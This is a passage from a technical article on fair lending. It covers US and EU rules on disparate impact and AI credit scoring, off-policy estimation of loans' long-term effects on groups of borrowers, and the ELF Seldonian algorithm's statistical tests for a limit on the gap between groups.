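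Measuring the gap is safer than training on it, but the CFPB has not expressly approved either practice. Lenders asked it to confirm that they could keep using estimates of race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The commentary bars lenders from considering information collected for a self-test when they evaluate creditworthiness, which looks hard to reconcile with using that information as training data.

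### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, Regulation B included an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to eliminate this kind of liability, known as disparate-impact liability, as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing the test that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It finalised the proposal unchanged in April 2026. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

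The CFPB relies on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB found no such phrase in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though a higher court set aside one of those decisions on other grounds. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims.

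The rule may not survive in its present form. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over its removal of the effects test, its new limits on special purpose programmes and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule.

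Restoring the effects test would not require a lender to equalise delayed impact. The test set no target for borrowers' later credit scores or savings, and a lender could keep a practice unless a less unequal alternative served its business as well. The four-band lender's single rule at ε = 11.25 costs 30% of its profit, so it would be hard to argue that the rule serves its business as well.

Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact, because the Supreme Court has recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its automated underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The disputed inputs included the average default rate at an applicant's college. The case concerned approvals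 and loan terms, not borrowers' finances years later.

New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule of its own, and mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down. They argue that the state is pushing them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that used a limit on the impact gap to satisfy a state regulator would face the same conflict. Predicting repayment more accurately for everyone is the approach most likely to satisfy both sets of rules, but it may not bring the gap within the chosen tolerance.

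### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those biases. It does not require equal approval rates or equal delayed impact. The original text applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to a lender depends on the status of that amendment.

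EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and religion. To address the shortage of group data, Article 10(5) of the Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so developers do not need this exception to use them.

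This permission could cover measuring a gap and training a classifier to reduce it. It is less clear that a gap in savings two years later is the kind of bias the article covers, because the Act links bias with harm to fundamental rights and with discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The original text also does not extend the permission to a bank that only uses another company's scoring system.

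The AI Act has no rule on separate cut-offs. EU directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit direct discrimination by race and sex in services offered to the public, so a bank that set cut-offs by either would normally break the law. The directives let member states adopt measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages, but a bank would need a basis in national law to use such measures. The directives also prohibit neutral criteria that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. A European lender therefore has a firmer legal reason than an American one to check whether a single rule affects groups unequally, though neither directive limits how far apart the groups' later finances may be.

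## Estimating the effect of a policy that has not been used

So far, the four-band lender has known exactly how much a loan changes each borrower's score. A real lender has to estimate this from past applicants, whose outcomes it has seen only under the current policy's decisions. If the current policy refused someone whom the candidate policy would approve, the lender can look up that person's score two years after the refusal, but not the score they would have had with the loan.

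Running the candidate policy on old applications produces new decisions, but not the outcomes that would have followed them. Weber and colleagues instead reuse the old outcomes, giving more weight to an outcome if the candidate policy is more likely than the current one to make the decision that led to it. This method, importance weighting, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions by learning from their results.

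### The records a lender needs

For every past applicant, approved or refused, the lender needs:

- the features that the current policy used, such as income and credit history
- the applicant's group
- the decision
- the probability with which the current policy made that decision
- the later outcome, I

The probability is easy to store at the time but hard to reconstruct later. Outcomes for refused applicants take the most effort to collect, because the lender has no further contact with them. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) followed up 787 applicants to a South African lender, which had turned most of them down. Interviewers reached 80% of the households, and a credit bureau supplied scores for nearly everyone. The bureau's records were also more reliable on debt than the interviews, in which half of the respondents who had borrowed from the lender in the past year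 said they had borrowed nothing.

Weber and colleagues' records also show whether each applicant repaid. A lender does not have this information for the people it refused, but needs it only to measure accuracy or to apply a limit that counts only applicants who would repay.

### Importance weighting

Write τ₀(x) for the current policy's probability of approving someone with features x, and τ(x) for the candidate's. The importance weight w is the candidate's probability of the recorded decision divided by the current policy's:

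Approved applicant: w = τ(x) / τ₀(x)

Refused applicant: w = (1 − τ(x)) / (1 − τ₀(x))

To estimate group A's mean impact under the candidate policy, the lender multiplies each past applicant's outcome by their weight and averages over the group's n_A applicants:

estimate of E[I | group A] = (1/n_A) Σ w I

It does the same for B, and the absolute difference between the two estimates is the estimated impact gap.

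Suppose four applicants have identical features. The current policy approves each with probability 25%, and the candidate policy would approve each with probability 75%. Anyone with these features later has a score of 660 if approved and 640 if refused. The current policy happens to approve one of the four.

| Applicant | Decision | Weight | Later score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | 660 | 1,980 |
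| 2 | Refused | 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 | 640 | 213.3 |
| 3 | Refused | 1/3 | 640 | 213.3 |
| 4 | Refused | 1/3 | 640 | 213.3 |
| Mean | | 1 | 645 | 655 |

The candidate policy would approve three of the four applicants on average, so their expected mean score under it is (3 × 660 + 640)/4, which is also 655. The one approved applicant counts as three, and the three refused applicants together count as one.

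Chance could have produced a different number of approvals. With two, the estimate would be 1,097, and with none it would be 213, although credit scores run only from 300 to 850. But if the lender could repeat the exercise many times, its estimates would average 655. This is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. The reason is a cancellation. Let I₁ be the mean impact of approval for people with features x and I₀ the mean impact of refusal. The expected value of one weighted record is

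τ₀ × (τ/τ₀) × I₁ + (1 − τ₀) × ((1 − τ)/(1 − τ₀)) × I₀ = τ I₁ + (1 − τ) I₀

The current policy's probabilities drop out, and the right-hand side is the mean impact under the candidate.

The lender can avoid the wild estimates of 1,097 and 213 by subtracting 640 from every score before weighting and adding it back at the end. The estimate is then 640 with no approvals, 655 with one and 670 with two, and the average is still 655. A lender should therefore weight changes in score, even when its limit applies to score levels.

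### When the weighting is valid

Weber and colleagues' proof that the estimate is unbiased rests on three assumptions, one of which is that decisions depend only on the recorded features. Loan officers who use their own judgement break this assumption. Suppose half the people in a score band would gain 40 points from a loan and the other half would lose 2.5, and that officers can often tell them apart in an interview but do not record what they learn. They approve 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. The lender's file shows a 50% approval rate for the band, so when the lender evaluates a candidate policy that approves the whole band, each approved record gets a weight of 2. The estimated mean gain is 31.5 points, but the true mean is 18.75. For the same reason, if the current policy used group membership, the lender has to include it among the features.

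The proof also assumes that a decision has the same effect whichever policy makes it. This can fail if the candidate policy approves many more people. Ten new hairdressers in one town will compete with each other for customers, and the lender cannot estimate that effect from the records of the first two it approved. The assumption also fails if the lender changes the terms of approval, for example by offering smaller loans or charging a higher interest rate.

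The remaining assumption, called support, is that the current policy had some chance of making every decision the candidate policy might make. If τ₀(x) is zero and τ(x) is not, calculating the weight for an approval requires dividing by zero, and the lender has no approved applicants with those features to weight.

### How small probabilities inflate the variance

Even when support holds, a very low chance of approval makes the estimate unreliable. The table uses the four-band lender's 75% band and a candidate policy that approves everyone in it. Refusal again counts as a gain of zero.

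| Current chance of approval | Weight on each approved record | Standard deviation of a weighted record | Standard error with 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 97 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 139 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 313 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 992 | 31.4 |

The true mean gain in this band is 18.75 points. In the last row the lender has records of 1,000 applicants, but only about ten received loans, and it learns about lending only from those ten. Hoeffding's inequality gives an even worse bound here, because its margin of error grows with the range of the weighted outcomes, which is 100 times as wide as in the first row.

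A lender can cap the weights to make the estimate less variable, but this introduces bias. If it caps the weight at 10 when the chance of approval is 1%, the estimated gain averages 1.9 points instead of 18.75. If most people with a low chance of approval belong to group A, capping understates A's gains more than other groups'. The lender could instead leave these people out, but the estimate would then describe a different population (*DOLCE*, 2025). The applicants it drops may be the people the candidate policy was meant to reach.

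### Adding a model of outcomes

The lender could also fit a statistical model that predicts a person's later outcome from their features and the decision, and then average the predictions under the candidate policy. This produces a steadier estimate, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the answer. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. For each applicant, their estimate is

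predicted outcome under the candidate policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the recorded decision)

The first term comes from the model alone. The second uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes.

Suppose the current policy approves half of the 75% band at random, the candidate would approve all of it, and the model predicts a gain of 10 points per loan when the true gain is 18.75. Approved applicants then do 8.75 points better than predicted on average. They make up half the records and each has a weight of 2, so the correction averages 8.75 and brings the estimate to the correct 18.75. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero, so the weights would not have biased the estimate. The estimate is called doubly robust because it needs only the model or the weights to be accurate, not both.

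If the model and the assumed chance of approval are both wrong, the errors partly offset each other in this example. If the lender also believes that the chance of approval was 40% when it was 50%, the doubly robust estimate is 20.9 points, compared with 23.4 from weighting alone and 10 from the model alone.

A longer version of the paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), reports experiments in which the combination also had lower variance than earlier methods. How much a lender benefits depends on whether it measures later scores or gains. With a 10% chance of approval and 1,000 applicants who all start at 640, weighting the later scores gives a standard error of 63 points. A good outcome model cuts this to about 10, almost entirely by removing the starting score from what is weighted. For gains, the standard error is already 9.9 without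 the model, and even a perfect prediction of the band's mean gain reduces it only to 9.7. Most of the remaining noise comes from who repays and who defaults, which the model cannot predict within a band.

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, apply the doubly robust estimate to a cap on the absolute difference between two groups' mean outcomes, the same form as the limit on the impact gap. They tested it on decisions about when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. They warn that a model on its own can be badly biased when the new policy differs greatly from the old one, and this bias carries over into the estimated gap.

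### Why an ordinary cut-off breaks the method

Most lenders use a fixed cut-off rather than approving at random, so every approval probability is zero or one. Taken literally, the support assumption then rules out every candidate policy except the current one.

Nothing in the formula's output reveals this. Suppose the four-band lender approves the top two bands and wants to evaluate a candidate that also approves the 75% band. The current policy refused everyone in that band and the candidate would refuse none of them, so their records have zero weight and add nothing to the estimate. Group A's estimated mean gain is 21.0 points, the same as under the current policy, but the true figure is 26.6. The missing 5.6 points are what loans to the 75% band would add to the group's mean gain. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) proves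 that the error always equals the expected outcome of the decisions that the current policy had no chance of making.

The estimate misses harm in the same way. If the candidate policy approved everybody, A's true mean gain would fall to 15.4 points, but the estimate would still be 21.0. A training procedure that compares thousands of policies could easily pick one that causes harm not visible in its records. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such records can drastically mislead learning, and collecting more of the same records does not help.

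Refusals are easier to evaluate than approvals if the lender assumes, as in most of the examples here, that a refusal leaves a score unchanged. The lender then knows what would happen if it refused people in B's 85% band, because it has records of their gains with loans and assumes they would gain nothing without them. It does not know what would happen if it approved people in A's 75% band. A lender with a fixed cut-off can therefore verify that lending less to B has narrowed the gap, but not that lending more to A has.

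Weber and colleagues suggest that support is easy to achieve because many classifiers already give every label a probability above zero. But those probabilities provide support only if the lender draws its decisions at random from them. If a classifier puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 70% and the lender approves everyone above 50%, the applicant's chance of approval is 100%.

A lender can use past changes in its own rules to estimate the effect of a policy it has not used. If it approved the 75% band in one year out of four, it has outcomes for both decisions, but it has to assume that the year with the looser rule was otherwise like the rest. Research on recommending products and web pages has another method, which lenders cannot use. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) handles fixed rankings by using the randomness in what users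 click, but loan applicants cannot choose to receive a loan that the lender has refused.

### Approving some applicants at random

The most dependable remedy is to approve a random share of the people just below the cut-off. For the four-band lender, each loan in the 75% band costs a quarter of the profit on a repaid loan. The lender needs about 365 such loans to estimate the mean gain in A's band to within 10 points either way, with 95% confidence. Together they would cost roughly the profit on 91 repaid loans. The lender would need some 61,000 applicants to make that many loans if it approved 10% of the band at random, or about 12,000 if it approved half.

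Karlan and Zinman persuaded a commercial lender to run an experiment of this kind in 2004. The lender made four-month loans at an annual interest rate of 200%, and the median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of a borrower's monthly income. Loan officers assessed about 3,000 new applicants and divided those they would normally refuse into 787 marginal cases and 705 hopeless ones. A computer then selected marginal cases at random for the officers to approve, with probability 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for the others. The officers had a financial reason to be cautious and made the loan in only 53% of the selected cases.

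Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. An index of all the outcomes in the survey, from income to optimism, was 0.07 standard deviations higher. However, the mental health index was 0.15 standard deviations lower (p = 0.06), mostly because of stress. These are the effects of being selected. Since only about half of those selected got a loan, the effects of the loan itself were roughly twice as large.

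The experiment did not cost the lender money overall. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary ones, and Karlan and Zinman put the profit at about $32 per marginal loan. The cut-off had evidently been too strict even for the lender's own purposes.

Because the computer's probabilities are on record, we can use importance weighting to estimate the effect of giving every marginal applicant a second look. The weights would be 2 for selected applicants with better scores and 4 for the other selected applicants. We can't use the results to estimate the effect on the 705 hopeless cases, because they had no chance of selection. We also can't estimate the effect of forcing officers to comply, because officers chose which of the selected applicants got the money.

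A lender that copies this design should use it only for people it expects a loan to help. Random approvals in the 50% band are hard to justify for the sake of data, because loans in that band do harm on average.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

A fixed cut-off also allows a comparison between applicants who score just above it and those who score just below. The two groups are almost identical, but only the first gets the loan, so if later outcomes jump at the cut-off, the loan is the likely cause. This method is called regression discontinuity. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds it into a general estimator for new policies. When the old policy was a fixed rule, the estimator relies on people near the decision boundary.

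Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, used the score cut-offs of British payday lenders. The loans averaged £260 for 17 days, at annual rates of around 500%. The researchers studied 735,192 first-time applicants, using records of almost every payday loan in the country in 2012 and 2013, matched to borrowers' credit files. Applicants did not know the cut-offs and could not adjust their scores to land just above a cut-off.

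Passing the cut-off raised the chance of getting a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points. The jump was smaller than 100 points because some applicants failed later checks and others borrowed from a competitor after a refusal. To find the effect of the loan itself, the researchers divided the jump in each outcome at the cut-off by 0.45. Six to twelve months after a loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment on some other debt, an increase of two-thirds, and 13 points more likely to have exceeded their overdraft limit.

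A lender that wants the effect of its own decisions should not make that division, because some of the people it refuses will borrow elsewhere, and those loans are part of the effect of refusing them. Passing the cut-off raised the chance of a missed payment by about 14 percentage points (31 × 0.45), which is closer to the figure that belongs in a lender's impact gap.

Both studies looked at small, very expensive loans to borderline applicants, yet the South African loans seem to have helped and the British ones to have hurt. This may be partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Gathergood and colleagues had only credit files, which do not record whether somebody kept a job or went hungry. But credit scores fell in Britain and did not change measurably in South Africa, so the choice of outcome cannot fully explain the difference. British borrowers also took out an average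 of six payday loans a year. Neither result would reliably predict the effect of a five-year car loan from a bank.

The estimate from a cut-off applies only to people close to it. At the four-band lender's break-even point, a loan raises the borrower's score by an average of 30 points, but it lowers the score of a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying by an average of 15 points. A lender that assumed the effect at the cut-off was the same for everyone below it would approve people whom its loans harm.

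### Modelling outcomes that nobody has observed

If a lender will not randomise and its candidate policy goes well below the cut-off, it has to extrapolate from people it approved to people it did not, and it should report how much its estimate depends on assumptions. A loan changes a score by between −150 and +75 points, and the 75% band is 30% of group A. With no further assumptions, A's mean gain under a policy that adds this band could be from −24 to +43.5 points.

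Weak assumptions narrow the range considerably. If people with a lower chance of repayment gain no more from a loan than people with a higher one, the 75% band gains at most 41.25 points, the same as the 85% band. If the lender also assumes that the gain falls by no more than 3 points for each percentage point drop in repayment chance, the 75% band gains at least 11.25 points, and A's mean lies between 24.4 and 33.4. The true value, 26.6, is inside this range, but the lender cannot check the second assumption against its own records.

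An outcome model that gives a single prediction for each refused applicant does not show this uncertainty, and it can distort the estimated gap even if its errors are the same size in both groups. Suppose the candidate policy approves everyone, and the model overestimates each previously refused person's gain by 10 points. The current policy refused 60% of A and 30% of B, so the estimated mean is 6 points too high for A and 3 points too high for B. The estimated gap is therefore 19.5 points, while the true gap is 22.5.

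Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove a similar result for lenders that see repayment only among people they approve. The distortion in the measured gap is the difference between the groups in refusal rate multiplied by the model's average error on refused applicants. For some of the fairness measures they study, the true gap is within the tolerance if the measured gap and the distortion are each below half the tolerance. They estimate the model's error on refused applicants by reweighting approved applicants who resemble them. This works better for a lender whose policy has changed over many rounds, because more kinds of people have had some chance of approval.

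### Whether loans affect groups differently

A lender can learn little about the impact gap from the average effect of a loan, and researchers have recently moved towards studying who benefits. Nielsen, Spaven and Meckler (2026) organised their review of 405 studies of lending to low-income borrowers around which borrowers gain, from which products and under what conditions.

The South African experiment comes close to measuring an impact gap. On the index of all outcomes, selection raised men's results by 0.094 standard deviations and women's by 0.027. The difference of 0.067 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.117, so the data are consistent with either a sizeable advantage for men or a small one for women. The experiment surveyed 626 households, enough to detect an average benefit but not to compare men and women precisely.

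Gathergood and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the effect of payday loans on defaults or credit scores. But they compared men and women with similar credit scores and other characteristics. The average effect could still differ between the groups if one had more members with low scores, because the effects varied strongly with the score. Among applicants in the bottom tenth of scores, a payday loan was associated with a fall of about 58 points in the credit bureau's own score, and in the top tenth with a rise of about 16. This pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, which come from an ordinary regression on all applicants that the researchers consider likely to be biased.

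*Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports a similar split in a randomised American trial of credit-builder loans, which lenders sell as a way to improve a credit score. The product had no effect on scores on average, but it lowered them for people who already had loans and raised them for people who did not. Suppose the effects were −10 and +10 points, and 60% of group A already had loans, compared with 40% of group B. A's mean score would fall by 2 points and B's would rise by 2, although both groups were offered the same product.

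The effect of a business loan may also depend on the borrower's background. Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues, in *Business Microloans for U.S. Subprime Borrowers*, compared start-ups on either side of a lender's automated cut-off. Those that got loans were far more likely to survive, and the effect was larger for owners with more education and less management experience. If education differs between two groups, equal access to these loans could widen the gap in business survival.

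The estimated effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* reports that when a Nigerian lender approved some digital loans automatically, borrowers' subjective well-being rose substantially, but there was no significant effect on financial health or women's economic empowerment. A lender that set its limit on well-being would therefore use a quite different estimate from one that set it on financial health.

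### Early indicators

A lender that cares about applicants' finances two or five years on may not want to wait that long. It can instead predict the final outcome from an early indicator, such as missed payments after six months. This is sound if the loan affects the final outcome only through the indicator, and the indicator predicts that outcome equally well with and without a loan. For a limit on the impact gap, the relationship between the indicator and the outcome also has to hold within each group.

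Measuring a loan's effects too early can mislead. In the first six months, payday loans appeared to reduce the share of a borrower's total debt that was in default on other products by 4 percentage points, though this estimate was too uncertain to pass the researchers' strict test for significance. Over the following six months, they raised that share by 7 percentage points. The cash helped people pay their other bills until they had to repay the loan. A lender that stopped measuring after two months could have concluded that its loans were improving borrowers' finances.

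An indicator can also move in the opposite direction from the outcome it stands for. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that used a strict scoring rule to offer credit to people whom traditional methods could not assess. Applicants just above the cut-off ended up with lower credit scores, but a subset who answered a survey reported significant economic benefits. In South Africa, people with higher credit scores did slightly worse on the index of well-being (a correlation of −0.10), although people with a score did better than people without one. Karlan and Zinman's study of small businesses in Manila, *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts*, found some evidence that credit raised profits, apparently because owners shed unproductive workers. Anyone who used the number of employees as an early sign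 of success would have counted the credit as a failure.

Differences between groups are harder to notice. Suppose loans make a missed payment 10 percentage points more likely in both groups, and a missed payment lowers the two-year score by 80 points in A, where people have fewer savings to recover with, and by 40 in B. The loans then lower the average borrower's score by 8 points in A and 4 in B. A model that pools the groups might estimate that a missed payment lowers everyone's score by 60 points. It would then predict a 6-point drop in both groups, and so no gap between them.

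Before relying on an early indicator, a lender should test it on past applicants whose final outcomes are known, separately for each group and for approved and refused applicants. It can then use the indicator in the outcome model of a doubly robust estimate, and correct the predictions as final outcomes arrive. Until then, bad early results are a reason to examine a policy more closely, though good ones are weak evidence that it is safe.

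## Training the classifier and testing it before use

With importance weights, a lender can estimate the impact gap of thousands of candidate policies from the same past records. Some of those policies will appear to meet the limit only because of luck in the sample. The lender needs a way to find a profitable policy and then check, with a known chance of error, that its gap is within the tolerance.

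Weber and colleagues' procedure, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), is a Seldonian algorithm, a type that Thomas et al. (2019) introduced. The user of such an algorithm defines the behaviour to avoid, and the algorithm limits the probability of returning a model that behaves that way.

### How ELF works

ELF first splits the lender's records at random into a search part and a test part. In their experiments, Weber and colleagues put 60% in the search part and 40% in the test part.

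ELF then uses the search part to find one candidate policy. A classifier has adjustable numbers, such as the weight it puts on income, and each combination of them is a different policy. ELF gives every policy it tries a cost and looks for the lowest. The cost depends on a prediction of how the policy will do in the later test:

predicted bound = estimated g + 2 × margin of error in the test

Here g is the impact gap minus the tolerance, and ELF estimates it from the search part. The margin depends on how many records the test part contains. If the predicted bound is safely below zero, the policy's penalty is its ordinary loss, such as the share of applicants it misclassifies. Otherwise the penalty is the largest loss that any policy could have, plus the predicted bound. Policies that look likely to fail therefore get a higher penalty than those that look likely to pass, and among the likely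 failures, those closer to passing get a lower penalty.

The search compares many policies on the same records, so it tends to choose one whose gap looks smaller on those records than it really is. ELF doubles the margin to allow for this. Weber and colleagues took the factor of two from earlier Seldonian algorithms because it had worked in practice, and the guarantee against harmful policies does not depend on it. A smaller factor would produce candidates that are more accurate but fail the test more often.

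The loss can be any measure of performance. A lender should use lost profit, because a search for the most accurate policy can favour harmful loans, as it did for group B in the four-band example.

Weber and colleagues searched using CMA-ES, a method that tries a batch of random settings and then draws the next batch from around the best ones. It works even though the quantity it minimises jumps at the point where a policy becomes likely to pass the test.

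ELF tests only the lowest-cost policy. It estimates g again, this time from the test part of the data, and adds a margin of error (no longer doubled) to get an upper bound U. The true g exceeds U with probability at most δ. If U is zero or less, ELF returns the policy. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The lender must then use the policy exactly as tested. ELF's classifiers give each applicant a probability of approval, and the test applies to decisions drawn at random from those probabilities. A lender that instead approves everyone with a probability above 50% is using a different, untested policy.

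### Why the test needs its own records

Suppose a lender used the same records to search for a policy and to test it, with δ = 0.05, and tried 20 policies whose true gaps were all just above the tolerance. Each would have about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%, and the lender would then pick a policy that had passed. In practice, policies evaluated on the same records have similar errors, which lowers the chance for 20 policies, but a search may try thousands, which raises it.

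If the lender uses separate records to choose a policy and to test it, luck in the test records can't affect the choice. The lender tests only that one policy, so the chance of wrongly passing it goes back to 5%.

The separation is easy to break by accident. If someone applied twice, both applications belong in the same part. An analyst who studies all the records before choosing features has let the test part influence the search.

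The split also makes the test less precise. A test on 40% of the records has a margin of error about 1.6 times as wide as a test on all of them would have.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Weber and colleagues prove that the probability of ELF returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most δ. Such a policy has a true g above zero, and ELF returns it only if U is zero or less, so g must be greater than U for this to happen. The margin of error keeps the probability of that at or below δ.

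The guarantee holds only if the three assumptions behind importance weighting are true, the margin of error is valid, and conditions have not changed since the lender collected its records. It doesn't depend on how the search found the candidate, so a lender can use any training method that doesn't use the test part of the data.

It could even test a model bought from another company, as long as that company had not trained the model on the test records. But the result would only be a pass or a fail. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by someone else's algorithm.

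The other theorem states that the probability of ELF returning an acceptable policy approaches 1 as the number of records grows. This requires that similar classifiers have similar costs, that the loss measured on a sample approaches the true loss, and that at least one policy falls below the limit by some margin. A tolerance of zero fails the last condition, because an absolute difference cannot be less than zero. The theorem doesn't specify how many records a lender needs.

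Refusing everyone always meets a cap on the gap in gains with room to spare, which causes trouble when records are scarce. Suppose the test part holds 200 applicants from group A and 800 from B, the tolerance is 5 points, and gains have a standard deviation of 60 points in each group. The margin of error on the gap is then 7.8 points, so a policy with that much variation fails even if its measured gap is zero, while refusing everyone still passes. Without a floor, ELF's search would move towards policies that make very few loans, and ELF could return one of them when it should return No Solution Found.

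Floors or a minimum profit prevent this. ELF accepts several limits at once and returns a policy only if it passes the test for each limit.

### Bounding an absolute difference

ELF's main version tests the average outcome of one group. To test a cap on the gap between two groups, Weber and colleagues suggest adding bound propagation, a technique from the 2019 algorithm RobinHood. Bound propagation starts with a range for each group's mean and carries those ranges through the formula for g, one operation at a time.

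Suppose the lender has 25,000 records and puts 40% of them in the test part, which then holds 2,000 applicants from A and 8,000 from B. The weighted gains have a standard deviation of 60 points in each group, about what the four-band lender would see in B with no limit on the gap. The estimated mean gains are 25 points for A and 30 for B, and δ is 0.05.

The lender needs a lower and an upper bound for each group. If it allows each of the four bounds an error probability of δ/4, or 0.0125, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. For a normal distribution, this means going 2.24 standard errors either side of the estimate:

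A's mean: 25 ± 2.24 × 60/√2,000 = 25 ± 3.0, or 22.0 to 28.0

B's mean: 30 ± 2.24 × 60/√8,000 = 30 ± 1.5, or 28.5 to 31.5

The lender subtracts A's range from B's by pairing opposite ends. B's mean minus A's is therefore at least 28.5 − 28.0 = 0.5 and at most 31.5 − 22.0 = 9.5. Taking the absolute value leaves this range unchanged because it is entirely positive, whereas a range from −2 to 6 would become 0 to 6. Subtracting the tolerance ε gives an upper bound on g of 9.5 − ε, so the policy passes if the tolerance is at least 9.5 points.

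Bound propagation has similar rules for sums, products, ratios and maximums, so users can write almost any limit without working out new statistics for it. In an example on Seldonian ML, a website for software of this kind, the user types in a formula that requires the ratio of men's to women's rates of positive predictions, and the inverse of that ratio, to stay above 0.9 with 95% confidence.

The disadvantage is that the ranges are too wide. The figure of 9.5 is based on A's true mean being at the bottom of its range and B's being at the top.

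### Testing the difference directly

For a simple difference between two means, a lender can do better with an equivalence test. It calculates one standard error for the difference:

√(60²/2,000 + 60²/8,000) = 1.5 points

It then checks both that B's mean exceeds A's by no more than ε and that A's exceeds B's by no more than ε. Each check can use the full 5% error limit, which corresponds to 1.645 standard errors, or 2.5 points. With an estimated gap of 5 points, the policy passes both checks if ε is at least 7.5 points.

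The lender does not have to divide δ between the checks, because a policy can break the limit in only one direction. A policy that breaks the limit must pass the check for that direction to be wrongly accepted, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, use a method that falls between these two. Their limit applies to the difference between the groups in how often a model makes a favourable prediction. They pair people from one group with people from the other, treat each pair's difference as one observation, and allow an error probability of δ/2 at each end of the range. If the lender in the example used each applicant only once, it would have 2,000 pairs and leave out 6,000 people from B.

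| Method | Margin of error | Smallest tolerance the policy can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate bounds | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Pairs of applicants | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Direct test of the difference | 2.5 | 7.5 |

To reach 7.5 with four separate bounds, the lender would need 3.3 times as many applicants in each group.

The choice of test also affects the search, because ELF doubles the margin there. With a tolerance of 10 points, the direct test lets the search accept a policy with an estimated gap of up to 5.1 points. With four separate bounds, the estimated gap would have to be below 1 point, so the lender would pay for a nearly equal policy to prove that it met a fairly loose limit.

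All the figures in the table assume that the measured gap is exactly 5 points. If the true gap is 5, the measured gap will be higher about half the time, so the policy has only an even chance of passing the direct test at a tolerance of 7.5. To pass nine times in ten, it needs a tolerance of about 9.4.

By the same reasoning as for the two checks, a lender with six pairs of groups can keep δ = 0.1 for each pair's limit. ELF tests one candidate, which must pass every test. If the candidate breaks any of the six limits, it passes the test for that limit with probability at most 0.1, so the chance that ELF returns a policy that breaks one or more limits is also at most 0.1. The earlier total of up to 60% came from adding up the six chances of error, and the lender doesn't need to cut δ to 1/60 for each limit to bring the overall chance down to 0.1.

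### How large weights affect the test

The calculations above treat the sample means as normally distributed, as ELF's t-test does. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption, but large weights widen the range it depends on. With weights of up to 20, score changes of −150 to +75 points become weighted changes of −3,000 to +1,500, a range of 4,500 points. If each bound again has an error probability of δ/4, the number of applicants needed in one group for a margin of 3 points is

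4,500² × ln(4/0.05) / (2 × 3²) ≈ 4.9 million

If no weight exceeded 1, the range would be 225 points and the lender would need about 12,300 applicants. Weights of 20 multiply the range by 20 and the number of applicants needed by 400.

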